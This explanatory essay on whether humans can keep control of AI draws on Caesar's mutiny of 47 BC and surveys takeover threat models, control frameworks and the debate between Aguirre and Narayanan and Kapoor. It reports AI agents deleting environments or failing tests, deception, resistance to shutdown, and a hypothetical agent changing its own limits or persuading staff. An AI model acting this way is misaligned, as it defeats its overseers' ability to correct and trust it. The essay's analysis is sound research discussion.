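# Whether humans can keep power over AI by controlling it, and what the history of human dominance suggests

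## Power, control and cooperation: the question and its terms

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject that spans AI safety and political theory. It concerns whether people can keep directing AI systems that act for long stretches without instruction, work in groups, and may come to outperform people at most tasks. Much of the debate draws on history. Humans have dominated other species, and small groups of humans have ruled large ones, by cooperating and by controlling tools, animals, soldiers and allies. Writers disagree about whether the same means would work on AI and whether people need them to work.

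Directing something stronger than oneself is an old problem. By 47 BC Julius Caesar had beaten his rival Pompey but still faced hostile Roman armies in Spain and North Africa. His veterans from the wars in Gaul refused to sail for Africa and marched on Rome to demand back pay, their discharge and the bonuses he had promised, according to *Caesar and the Mutiny of 47 B.C.* The biographer Suetonius writes that Caesar went before the Tenth Legion, against his friends' advice, and disbanded it. When he called the men "citizens" instead of "soldiers", they answered that they were his soldiers and insisted on following him to Africa, although he declined their service. Even then he punished the most insubordinate by taking away a third of the booty and land he had meant for them.

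The ancient writers give different reasons for the men's change of mind. Suetonius credits Caesar's authority. Appian's *Civil Wars* treats the demand for discharge as a bargaining move by soldiers who wanted money and expected Caesar to raise the subject himself, since he still had wars to finish. Once he discharged them, Appian says, they feared that they would miss the triumph and the gains of the African war, and that both Caesar and his opponents would regard them as enemies. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* adds that they feared a severe penalty. All three wrote more than a century and a half after the event, so the story that Caesar ended the mutiny with a single word may be more dramatic than accurate. They agree, though, that he kept command of an army that could have killed him that afternoon.

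People who direct many capable AI agents may be in Caesar's position, or may only seem to be. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Typically a developer connects a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text, to software that lets it run commands, open files and read the results. The program repeats these steps until it finishes or someone stops it. By the second half of 2026 such agents were writing and changing software at large companies, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon had made its in-house coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers. The paper also describes an espionage campaign in which an allegedly state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude Code carry out much of the tactical work by itself, sending requests faster than any human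 operator could. Most agents acted on digital systems, though a growing number acted on the physical world. Researchers had documented some agents that ran destructive commands or disclosed sensitive information.

### Tools, subordinates and allies

Power is the ability to get what one wants across many aims, even against resistance. Control is the narrower ability to set a goal, direct a system towards it, and correct, replace or stop the system when it departs from it. A bus driver controls a bus but gains little power from doing so, while the owner of the bus company may have considerable power without knowing how to drive.

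Cooperation is several agents acting together for a result that each prefers to what it could get alone. Most of Caesar's power came from cooperation, since no one can hold a province alone. But the mutineers were cooperating too, which made them dangerous. If only one soldier had refused to sail, Caesar could have punished him as a deserter.

People exercise control through tools and subordinates, but only subordinates can refuse. A tool, such as a sword, extends its user's abilities and has no aims of its own. It can break, but it cannot disobey. A subordinate acts on another's orders and could refuse them, though usually not without consequences. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed several times to help the villagers whom American soldiers were killing, and challenged the orders of the officer on the ground. An essay in War on the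 Rocks retells the episode, then describes a hypothetical version with a drone overhead in Thompson's place. A commander who replaces subordinates with tools gains obedience but loses the people who might refuse his worst orders.

An ally has its own aims and helps while interests coincide, so it can refuse to take part at all. King Juba of Numidia, who brought his army to support Caesar's enemies in Africa, had a kingdom to look after and could have taken his men home.

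Which of these roles an AI agent fills is part of the dispute. Developers train their models to decline some requests, which a sword cannot do, but such a trained refusal differs from Thompson's. Chin and colleagues treat simple AI systems as things that others use, but would count more autonomous ones as setting goals if their behavior is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not they are conscious. One agent might also fill several roles, acting as a tool when it sorts a spreadsheet and as something closer to a subordinate when it runs a project for a week.

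### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues argue that writers on AI "loss of control" rarely establish what control is and what people would lose. Starting from what people want control for, they define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever people do, or a fair lottery, which a player may win but cannot win reliably.

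They call whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. The two can overlap. A delivery company is an entity whose system includes its trucks and drivers, and each driver is also an entity. They write control as a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s, which equals "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it. An entity controls a goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. So an entity can control one goal and not another, even when one is a step towards the other. If a truck breaks down, the company loses control of that truck's round but can still deliver the parcels with a replacement.

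This sense of "control" is broader than command over a system. On Chin and colleagues' account, people could in principle be in control without directly controlling any AI, as long as they still got the food, shelter and company they wanted. When it covers enough goals, control in this sense means nearly the same as power.

Being in control has four requirements in their framework:

- The entity must be able to set goals, and to reset them when circumstances change.
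- Its system must run a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, again and again.
- The system must have enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs it. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. A heater that copes in mild weather may fail in a blizzard, and so will a powerful one whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year.
- Where parts of the system pursue goals of their own, those goals must align sufficiently with the goals of the whole. They need to do so only where they meet: it is no business of the delivery company that a driver wants to learn the guitar.

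Caesar met all four conditions in 47 BC, some of them perhaps narrowly. He could reset his goals, or made his men believe he could. In the *Roman History* he tells them that he no longer needs them, and a general who can fight with other troops does not have to let these ones decide his plans. His loop was close and personal. Suetonius records that he watched closely for deserters and mutineers and overlooked other faults, and Appian says he went to the rioting soldiers himself and asked what they wanted. His capacity lay in rewards, punishments and other soldiers. He had put a second legion around his house and at the city gates, and earlier in the civil war he had discharged the entire Ninth Legion in disgrace while Pompey was still in the field. He had arranged alignment well beforehand. He gave the men weapons inlaid with silver and gold, partly so that they would hold on to them harder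 in battle, and the land and booty they hoped for depended on his winning, so they did not have to share his wish to rule Rome.

Suppose a software company has a few dozen engineers and thousands of AI agents that write, test and release its code. The engineers set the goals at first. Chin and colleagues describe two ways people can lose the ability to set goals. Managers may adopt goals that an AI system proposed without weighing them against what the organisation is for. Or a firm may have spent so much on a system built for one purpose that changing its purpose is too expensive, and perhaps impossible if the process is fully automated.

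The loop is harder for the company to run than it was for the general. Agents act faster than people can read, so the engineers have to rely on samples, automatic alarms or other agents, and a person who is supposed to approve every step may stop checking. Something similar happened with a much simpler system at Starbucks in South Korea. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company ran a promotion with a slogan that many Koreans took as mocking the democracy movement. A generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, some of them signing without opening the attachments, and staff had reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

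Capacity can fail when there is too much to handle at once. An office that deals well with one complaint may be overwhelmed by a thousand on the same day, and engineers with a thousand agents to correct face the same problem. Capacity can also shrink over time as AI takes over people's work. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna could still find people with the right skills, but a firm in a trade that had stopped training them could not.

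Alignment can fail when an agent meets a target without serving its purpose. If a delivery company counts barcode scans at the right address as deliveries, a driver may scan each parcel and keep it. An agent told to make every test pass could delete the tests that fail. Human employees usually know without a rule that they should not embarrass the company, but Chin and colleagues doubt that AI systems have enough of this tacit knowledge. More rules are the obvious remedy, but rules that hold an agent to the company's purposes also tend to limit how it can respond to surprises, so a company that wants resourceful agents will feel some pressure to loosen them.

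Caesar had some advantages that AI developers lack. His soldiers already wanted land and money when he met them, and after ten years in Gaul he knew this. The developer of an AI model can shape its aims by training it, in a way no general could, but is less able to tell what aims have resulted. The company can also switch an agent off without bloodshed, as long as the command works and the business can do without the agent's labour.

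Chin and colleagues leave to further work the situations in which several entities react to one another and to whoever is trying to control them. This leaves a gap in the framework where the comparison with an army matters most, because a mutiny is such a situation. A legion may revolt even if every soldier looks well paid, well watched and loyal enough when his officers consider him individually.

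### Control of what, and by whom

Writers on AI use "control" to mean control of an AI system, control of what happens to humanity, or control by some humans over others. Each can fail while another holds. Many writers define loss of control as a failure to constrain the AI itself and assume that the other kinds of control will then be lost too, but Chin and colleagues object that it is not always clear how this would happen.

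According to Chin and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rewrote a whole software environment in December 2025, causing a regional outage of Amazon's cloud service that lasted more than thirteen hours. Amazon had lost control of an AI system, but it could recover, so humanity as a whole had not lost control of anything significant. Chin and colleagues distinguish ordinary failures from disasters by whether recovery is possible. They illustrate this with the Titanic, which would have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but sank with five.

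In the reverse case, which is slower and harder to see, people could lose control of their future even though every machine does as its operator intends. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for connecting businesses' own software to large language models. Each customer might have perfect control of its system, and all of them might still make the same mistake at once, because the models share training data and blind spots. Chin and colleagues also cite a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes, in this case towards conservative positions, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The feed could have this effect while working as X intended. One experiment on one network is weak evidence about humanity as a whole, and the suggestion that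 such biases could compound over years until they distort what humanity wants is still conjecture.

Control by some humans over others is a separate matter. A government whose drones always followed orders would have complete control of its AI systems, but the people beneath the drones would have less control of their lives than before. If a few hundred people held every obedient AI system in the world, humans would control AI, but that would be little comfort to everyone else. People can also lose this kind of control while the machines keep working as before. A government that loses an election gives up its hold over the citizens, and its successor takes control of the police computers. Such a loss is not always bad. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good and that control over other people, as in slavery, is not.

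### Four views

Writers who ask whether humans will stay in power have given four main answers. Some hold that humans dominate other species through superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate us. Others reply that humans rule by cooperating and controlling things stronger than themselves, and that AI systems will add to the power of the people who direct them. A third group holds that ordinary people have a say because rulers and employers need their work, taxes and military service, and that people will lose that say once AI can supply these instead, even if no AI system ever disobeys. A fourth group argues that humans do not need full control, because laws and bargains would leave both sides better off than conflict and so protect people even from AI systems they cannot command.

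## The view that more capable AI would take power from humans

Gorillas have no say in whether people clear their forests or protect them. The second species argument treats this as a warning. If humans build something that exceeds them as they exceed other animals, they may end up with as little say as gorillas have. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives the argument in roughly this form:

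1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because they have superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate them in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be a species with such abilities.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk* mentions only cognitive abilities. It adds that the future would lose most of its value if AI took power from humans, which is a further claim, since people could lose power to something that governed well.

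### Versions of the argument

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) states the simplest version of the argument, that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. This rule has many exceptions among people, since officers often command soldiers more intelligent than they are. Better-known versions of the argument give more reason to believe the rule when the gap in intelligence is large.

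In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Autonomy matters because a gorilla in a well-run reserve may be safe and well fed while people still set the reserve's boundaries.

In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's "off switch", since humans can be killed and chimpanzees certainly had reasons to do it. His answer was that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people, would be much better at this and could make sure that the command to switch it off never worked.

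Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument and added premises about the AI's goals. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He sees a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build AGIs much more intelligent than themselves and that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He also expects those goals to be misaligned, meaning different from what developers or users intended, and expects the AGIs to gain control of humanity's future. He thinks whether they gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well humans cooperate. Ngo is most confident that people will build AGIs much more intelligent than themselves and least confident that these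 will be agents with large-scale goals. He also concedes that his reasoning about goals may be too anthropomorphic.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary". He calls the logic "very far from airtight" but likes the intuition, which he also expresses as advice to chimpanzees to be careful about inventing humans. This version supports alarm without predicting that humans will lose. Ngo defends a similar attitude with an analogy from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people might doubt that the message was real or that the aliens were hostile, but they should still prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to tiny risks. If the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%,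 he would suspect that the concepts behind the argument were confused.

### Intelligence and coordination

Evidence from other animals suggests that intelligence alone is not enough for dominance. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees share their habitat with lions and leopards, do not reshape it for their own purposes, and fairly often die in encounters with these less intelligent animals. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to dominate them, and that a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but has no power over people. Humans may be the only animals whose intelligence gave them dominance, and one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

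Several readers of the post replied that humans had crossed a threshold. People pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the one before. One reader said he would have had far less influence over the world if chimpanzees had raised him. This reply defends the claim that human abilities explain human dominance, but it changes which abilities matter. On this view, to take power from humans, an AI system would have to be better than people at accumulating knowledge and acting together, however well it did on tests of reasoning. Katja Grace of AI Impacts counts the social basis of human success as an objection to the argument that more capable AI would take power.

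It may also make the argument stronger, because AI systems have advantages in the very things that set humans apart from chimpanzees. It can take twenty-five years to educate and train one tax specialist, who eventually retires. A law firm that trains a model to do tax law can run ten thousand copies by the end of the week if it has the computers, all with the same starting knowledge. When one copy finds a better method, the firm can give it to the rest. The *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, predicts that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups "much larger and more effective than collections of humans". *Precedents for the unprecedented* likewise lists coordination, along with planning and persuasion, as a means by which AI could take hold of institutions. On this view no single AI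 has to be a genius, because ten thousand competent agents that share what they know could outdo a large company whose staff have to explain things to one another.

This argument has two difficulties. First, AI might not cross any new threshold. Chimpanzees barely accumulate knowledge, but humans and AI systems both can, so the difference between humans and AI may be one of speed. The forum post expresses uncertainty about how much being better at accumulating knowledge would matter. Second, most of the models' knowledge comes from human writing, and people can read what the models write.

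The other difficulty is that the copies' ability to coordinate does not determine whom they will coordinate with. Ten thousand copies of a model may work for a thousand rival firms. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales writes that an alliance among AI systems would depend on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, what humans could offer them, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. Soldiers in a Roman legion could coordinate very well, and for most of the Gallic wars they used that ability to serve Caesar. The cooperative version of the argument is therefore stronger on what AI systems could do together, but it leaves open whether they would do it against humans.

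### Why a capable AI would come into conflict with people

The argument that more capable AI would come into conflict with humans depends on a premise about the AI's aims, because a being can be more capable than its neighbours and want nothing they have. Ngo makes the same point about humans, who succeeded through their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence.

Writers on AI usually supply the missing premise with an argument called instrumental convergence. AI agents that choose actions because they promote some goal will tend to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, even if their goals are very different, because these things help with almost any goal. An agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, just as a person can save for a house without loving money.

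Even agents that want the same thing do not always fight for it. The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price devised the Hawk-Dove game in 1973 to explain why animals so often avoid serious fights. In the game, two animals compete for food worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Two hawks fight, and each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk takes all of V from a dove, which retreats, and two doves get V/2 each. If C is greater than V, neither type drives out the other, and the population settles where a fraction V/C are hawks. If V is 2 and C is 10, for example, a fifth of the animals are hawks. A reader of the forum post used the game to argue that real conflicts are seldom like chess, where the better player wins. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on the same tradition to argue that agents who are powerful relative to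 each other often reach some outcome other than conquest.

By the same formula, hawks take over completely if the harm from losing a fight (C) is smaller than the value of the prize (V). The model also assumes evenly matched contestants, but gorillas have never been able to do enough harm to deter people from cutting down a forest. So the game is reassuring only as long as humans could do serious damage to an AI system that attacked them.

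Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that humans could not keep power over a superintelligence. They mean the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They argue that developers train AI systems without designing their aims, so the systems do not end up with the aims developers train for. They compare this to evolution. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains the comparison with an example that Yudkowsky uses. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but very few men who learn this respond by donating to as many sperm banks as possible. They understand what evolution selected for but do not want it, and a superintelligence might likewise understand its developers perfectly and pursue something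 else.

On this view, an AI that took power could kill people without being hostile. In Yudkowsky's often-repeated line from 2008, "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you", but it can use your atoms for something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a wider school of thought whose members say they cannot predict in detail what an escaped superintelligence would do, but expect that it would eventually divert resources that humans need to live. They also hold that nobody could regain control of it or change its goals once it had escaped, so Yudkowsky and Soares take little comfort from the usual way of making technology safe, by learning from accidents. They do not object to intelligence itself, and their colleague Malo Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a radically smarter AI could bring otherwise impossible abundance if people could steer it.

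The comparison with evolution supports part of this case, because it shows that selecting for one result can produce a creature that wants another. But AI developers inspect their systems' aims and retrain the systems when those aims go wrong, though imperfectly, and nothing like this happened during human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the AI's aims to be so demanding, and the AI so strong, that it leaves people nothing, but a system could have an odd aim that doesn't require all of the Earth.

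### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, returned to the subject later in 2025. Aguirre, in *Control Inversion* (2025), argues that superintelligence would escape human control even if developers got its aims right. He says that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if it has five properties:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what it is doing
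- goal modification, so that they can change what it is trying to do
- behavioral boundaries, which it stays within
- decision override, so that they can overrule it
- emergency shutdown.

Aguirre sets five conditions for controlling a system, whereas Chin and colleagues ask whether people can reach their goals. So even if Aguirre is right that nobody could hold a superintelligence to them, he still has to show that people would lose control of their own affairs.

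He gives three arguments that they could not hold it to the conditions. The first is that control is adversarial. A person who restrains a system is in conflict with it, and will lose if the system is faster, more strategic and more capable, whatever the initial restraints were. This assumes that the system minds being restrained. A corrigible system, one that accepts correction and shutdown, would not. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting limits it could overcome, and that saying it does so because it values accepting them restates the alignment problem. The paper allows that such a system might accept limits for its own reasons, because it governs better when people trust it. Its historical example is the Roman dictator, an emergency official who was supposed to give up his powers, though Caesar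 became dictator for life. The paper notes that such arrangements have tended to expand when the conditions that kept them stable weakened.

Aguirre's second argument applies even if the AI is not hostile. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company, so that while she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through nearly seventeen days. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who discusses the paper in *Import AI 435* (2025), explains that the staff cannot wait weeks for every answer, so they find well-meaning ways to work around her until the company more or less runs itself. She could still dismiss people and sign documents, but most of what she signed would be out of date. In Aguirre's version, her goals and the company's also diverge, but the difference in speed would be a problem even if they did not. He concludes that even with perfect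 alignment, control would be either impossible or meaningless.

*Ant aligned humans*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, puts humans in the AI's position to show why perfect alignment might disappoint. He imagines humans who do what ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it. In one of his stories, a disease spreads that these humans could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world. Studying disease would have served the ants better, but the ants could not have supervised the research.

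The example of the slow executive is the strongest part of Aguirre's case, because she loses control without anyone rebelling. Its strength depends on how much of the company really runs fifty times faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence would become more competent only in "slow motion", since major experiments take months or years however intelligent the experimenter is. In the paper's simulation, greater intelligence reduces the time spent on fruitless search but not on essential tests. The simulation assumes that these tests take a fixed time, and the result follows fairly directly from that, so it is weak evidence about how long real tests would take. The point still seems right for drugs and factories, where the executive would have time to review what the company was doing. It seems to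 apply less to software, where a test may take seconds.

AI Impacts also replies that people could use AI to speed up their own part in decisions. With a fast, honest AI adviser, the executive could learn in the morning which three of the night's thousand decisions mattered. But she would then depend on the adviser, and somebody would have to check its work.

Aguirre's third argument is that developers and governments will not do what control requires, even where control is possible. Companies race each other, customers save money by delegating more to AI, and systems may come to copy and spread themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that people give control away before anyone takes it. It reports that leading developers have publicly called the pace too fast while saying that none of them can slow down alone. It also cites a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly,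 which warned that showing people can prevent a critical incident now gives no assurance that they can keep control of more capable systems.

Aguirre concludes from all this that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it as a tool does. A crane adds to its operator's power because it has no plans of its own for the site. A system that sets its own intermediate goals, acts faster than its owner can follow and knows the business better would hold the power itself, leaving the owner in charge only in name. Aguirre therefore thinks a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because it would only determine who releases an uncontrollable power into the world. He allows that a safe route might exist in theory, through systems whose properties developers can prove mathematically and whose abilities they expand gradually, but it would require a near-complete reversal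 of current priorities.

Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and says that such arguments are getting harder to rebut, because behaviour that people like Aguirre predicted years ago now appears in deployed systems. Aguirre's examples include deception and resistance to shutdown. These behaviours are evidence that AI systems can work against their developers, but weaker evidence that control must fail, since the systems were far short of superintelligence.

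### What people would lose

Bales examines whether humans would lose power if AI systems acquired a great deal of it and had no concern for human flourishing, a step that Aguirre and many others pass over quickly. Bales shows that the answer depends on which kind of power is meant. "Power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, while "power-to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to from the resulting wealth, and her patients gain it too, because they live. Instrumental convergence suggests that AI systems will seek power-to, but inferring directly from this that humans will lose power treats power-to as if it were power-over.

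Bales then distinguishes three ways humans could be worse off. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. A good basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consent and the coach uses it to help them. Incapacitation is when people lose the capacity to make good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is when humanity loses influence over the direction of civilisation. It could happen to people who were otherwise comfortable, like the gorillas in the reserve.

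Powerful AI comes closest to implying domination, at least in the sense that AI systems could control people if they chose. Systems that ran armies and economies without having to consider human interests would plausibly have that power. It is less clear whether they would use it. They might want human labour, or want to stop humans from switching them off or building a rival. Both motives require what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, in which AI is strong enough to overpower humans but still has something to gain or fear from them. A much stronger AI might have no reason to control people. Even inside the zone, AI systems might do better by trading than by using force, since people would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own.

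Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on how far-reaching the AI's goals are. A system whose goal is to give advice on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, may have a use for everything people own. It could then ruin people by taking what they live on, without ruling them and regardless of whether they were useful or dangerous to it. In Bales's example of disenfranchisement without incapacitation, humans keep most of the Earth, perhaps because their weapons make it too hard to take, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

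Bales's test covers only AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand or shape. The example of the slow chief executive is closer to that possibility, so his doubts about takeover do not resolve her problem.

For the takeovers he considers, Bales thinks Yudkowsky and Bostrom are largely right about what would follow if their assumptions held. The assumptions include that AI systems will have far-reaching goals that humans fail to control, that these systems will outnumber people and greatly outperform them, and that force will work better than trade. Another is that humans will voluntarily give these systems a great deal of power, which is partly for humans to decide. Bales finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and is sceptical of takeover, though he regards the question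 as unsettled.

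## The view that humans keep power because they control AI

Many predictions of an AI takeover assume that people will hand AI systems a great deal of power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can avoid this by treating AI much as they treat other powerful machines. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world greatly, but over decades. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this will take drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

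### Technology and human power

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, humans are powerful because of their technology. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another of these tools. On this view, the second species argument is wrong to compare AI with an unaided human brain, because AI would face people who also have AI.

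Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A model might be better at bookkeeping than any accountant and still be unable to pay an invoice, because nobody has given it access to the bank account. Writers who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that people can stop very capable systems from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on giving such systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

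Their definition of power fits humanity's dealings with nature better than its dealings with rivals. If two hostile armies both acquire rifles, each can do more damage, but neither gains an advantage over the other. AI tools could likewise increase what people can do and still leave them weaker than AI agents that have improved faster. So the argument also depends on the claim that AI agents will not become far more powerful than people who use AI.

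Narayanan and Kapoor do make this claim. They think the main human weakness is speed, and that few important tasks depend on it. Chess is an exception, where a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Controlling a nuclear reactor also requires faster reactions than any person has, but engineers automate the fast parts with narrow systems and keep people in charge of the whole. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

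In their reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to prove most estimates of its limits wrong. They see no reason why the limit on forecasting should lie at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark that limit, but researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of superforecasters with good software did better still. They answer the objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale by saying that size can't be either, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

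Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that Alexander had misread them and that they had never said human ability was fixed. Better polling, better software and AI all raise it, so progress in AI can improve humans' performance as well as AI's.

This answer deals with the history of forecasting, but chess remains a problem for it. A grandmaster with a chess program plays far better than any grandmaster of 1980 but contributes almost nothing to the result. If enough important work turned out to be like chess, people with AI could keep pace with AI while contributing almost nothing themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think little important work will be like this, but neither side can yet prove its forecast about future systems.

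### Ordinary kinds of control

Discussions of AI control concentrate too much on two methods, in Narayanan and Kapoor's opinion. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other requires a person to approve every action. That throws away most of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes a rubber stamp, as some approvers at Starbucks in South Korea seem to have done, or loses business to a less careful competitor. They expect most useful control to fall somewhere between these extremes, and they point to methods that engineers already use:

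- Audits check how well a system meets its stated goals, both before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour.
- The rule of "least privilege", from computer security, gives a system access only to what its task requires.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt one that crosses a set limit. Stock markets got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
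- Designers can make actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop could hide customers' card numbers from the agent, hold every payment for a day, and let the agent approve no more than £5,000 in total until a member of staff has checked the refunds. Even an agent that tried to rob the shop could approve only £5,000 before somebody looked, and the staff would have a day to cancel the payments. The shop doesn't need to know the agent's goals to do this, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

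Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will usually want such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is four big companies working on self-driving cars. Waymo was the most careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits, and Narayanan and Kapoor left its outcome open. Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. In their view, competition did not make social media companies careful, partly because it is hard to show that a particular harm came from a particular feed. It is much easier to tell which car hit someone. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be more like the social media case.

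Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would trust an AI with absurdly literal aims to make important decisions, because it would first have to pass many small tests. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They admit that a system might behave well only until it had power, and that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem, and say developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI to detect deception, and strengthen whatever a hostile system might attack.

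Alexander and his colleagues do not believe organisations are this patient. Shortly before they wrote, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without much involvement from their hospitals. On this reading, the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and the careful hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor studied matter less. The study of doctors is weaker evidence than the Grok incident, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still writes the prescription.

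The AI Futures Project also objects that control alone is not enough against a capable enemy. Spam filters and good passwords work against ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service also has to find out whose side its employees are on, because some of them may be working for the enemy. Alexander and his colleagues therefore value control for an early period, while AI is near the human level, and expect it to fail later unless the AI is also aligned. The shop's limits on its refund agent, for example, would hold until the agent found a way to change them or talked an employee into doing so.

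Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable in an essay about business and regulation, but the omission matters more here because armies have often decided who keeps power. The AI Futures Project also counts the military among the three most important adopters of AI, along with governments and AI companies.

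### How they defended the view in 2026

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but worried more than they did about risks. He thought AI might be dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" laws that would stop companies from releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. But they argued that such laws would be costly and would soon fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no comparable bottleneck and freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

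Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Programs that search software for security flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone could download them. They made software safer because defenders had them too and knew their own systems better than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites. They also acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the American federal government does badly.

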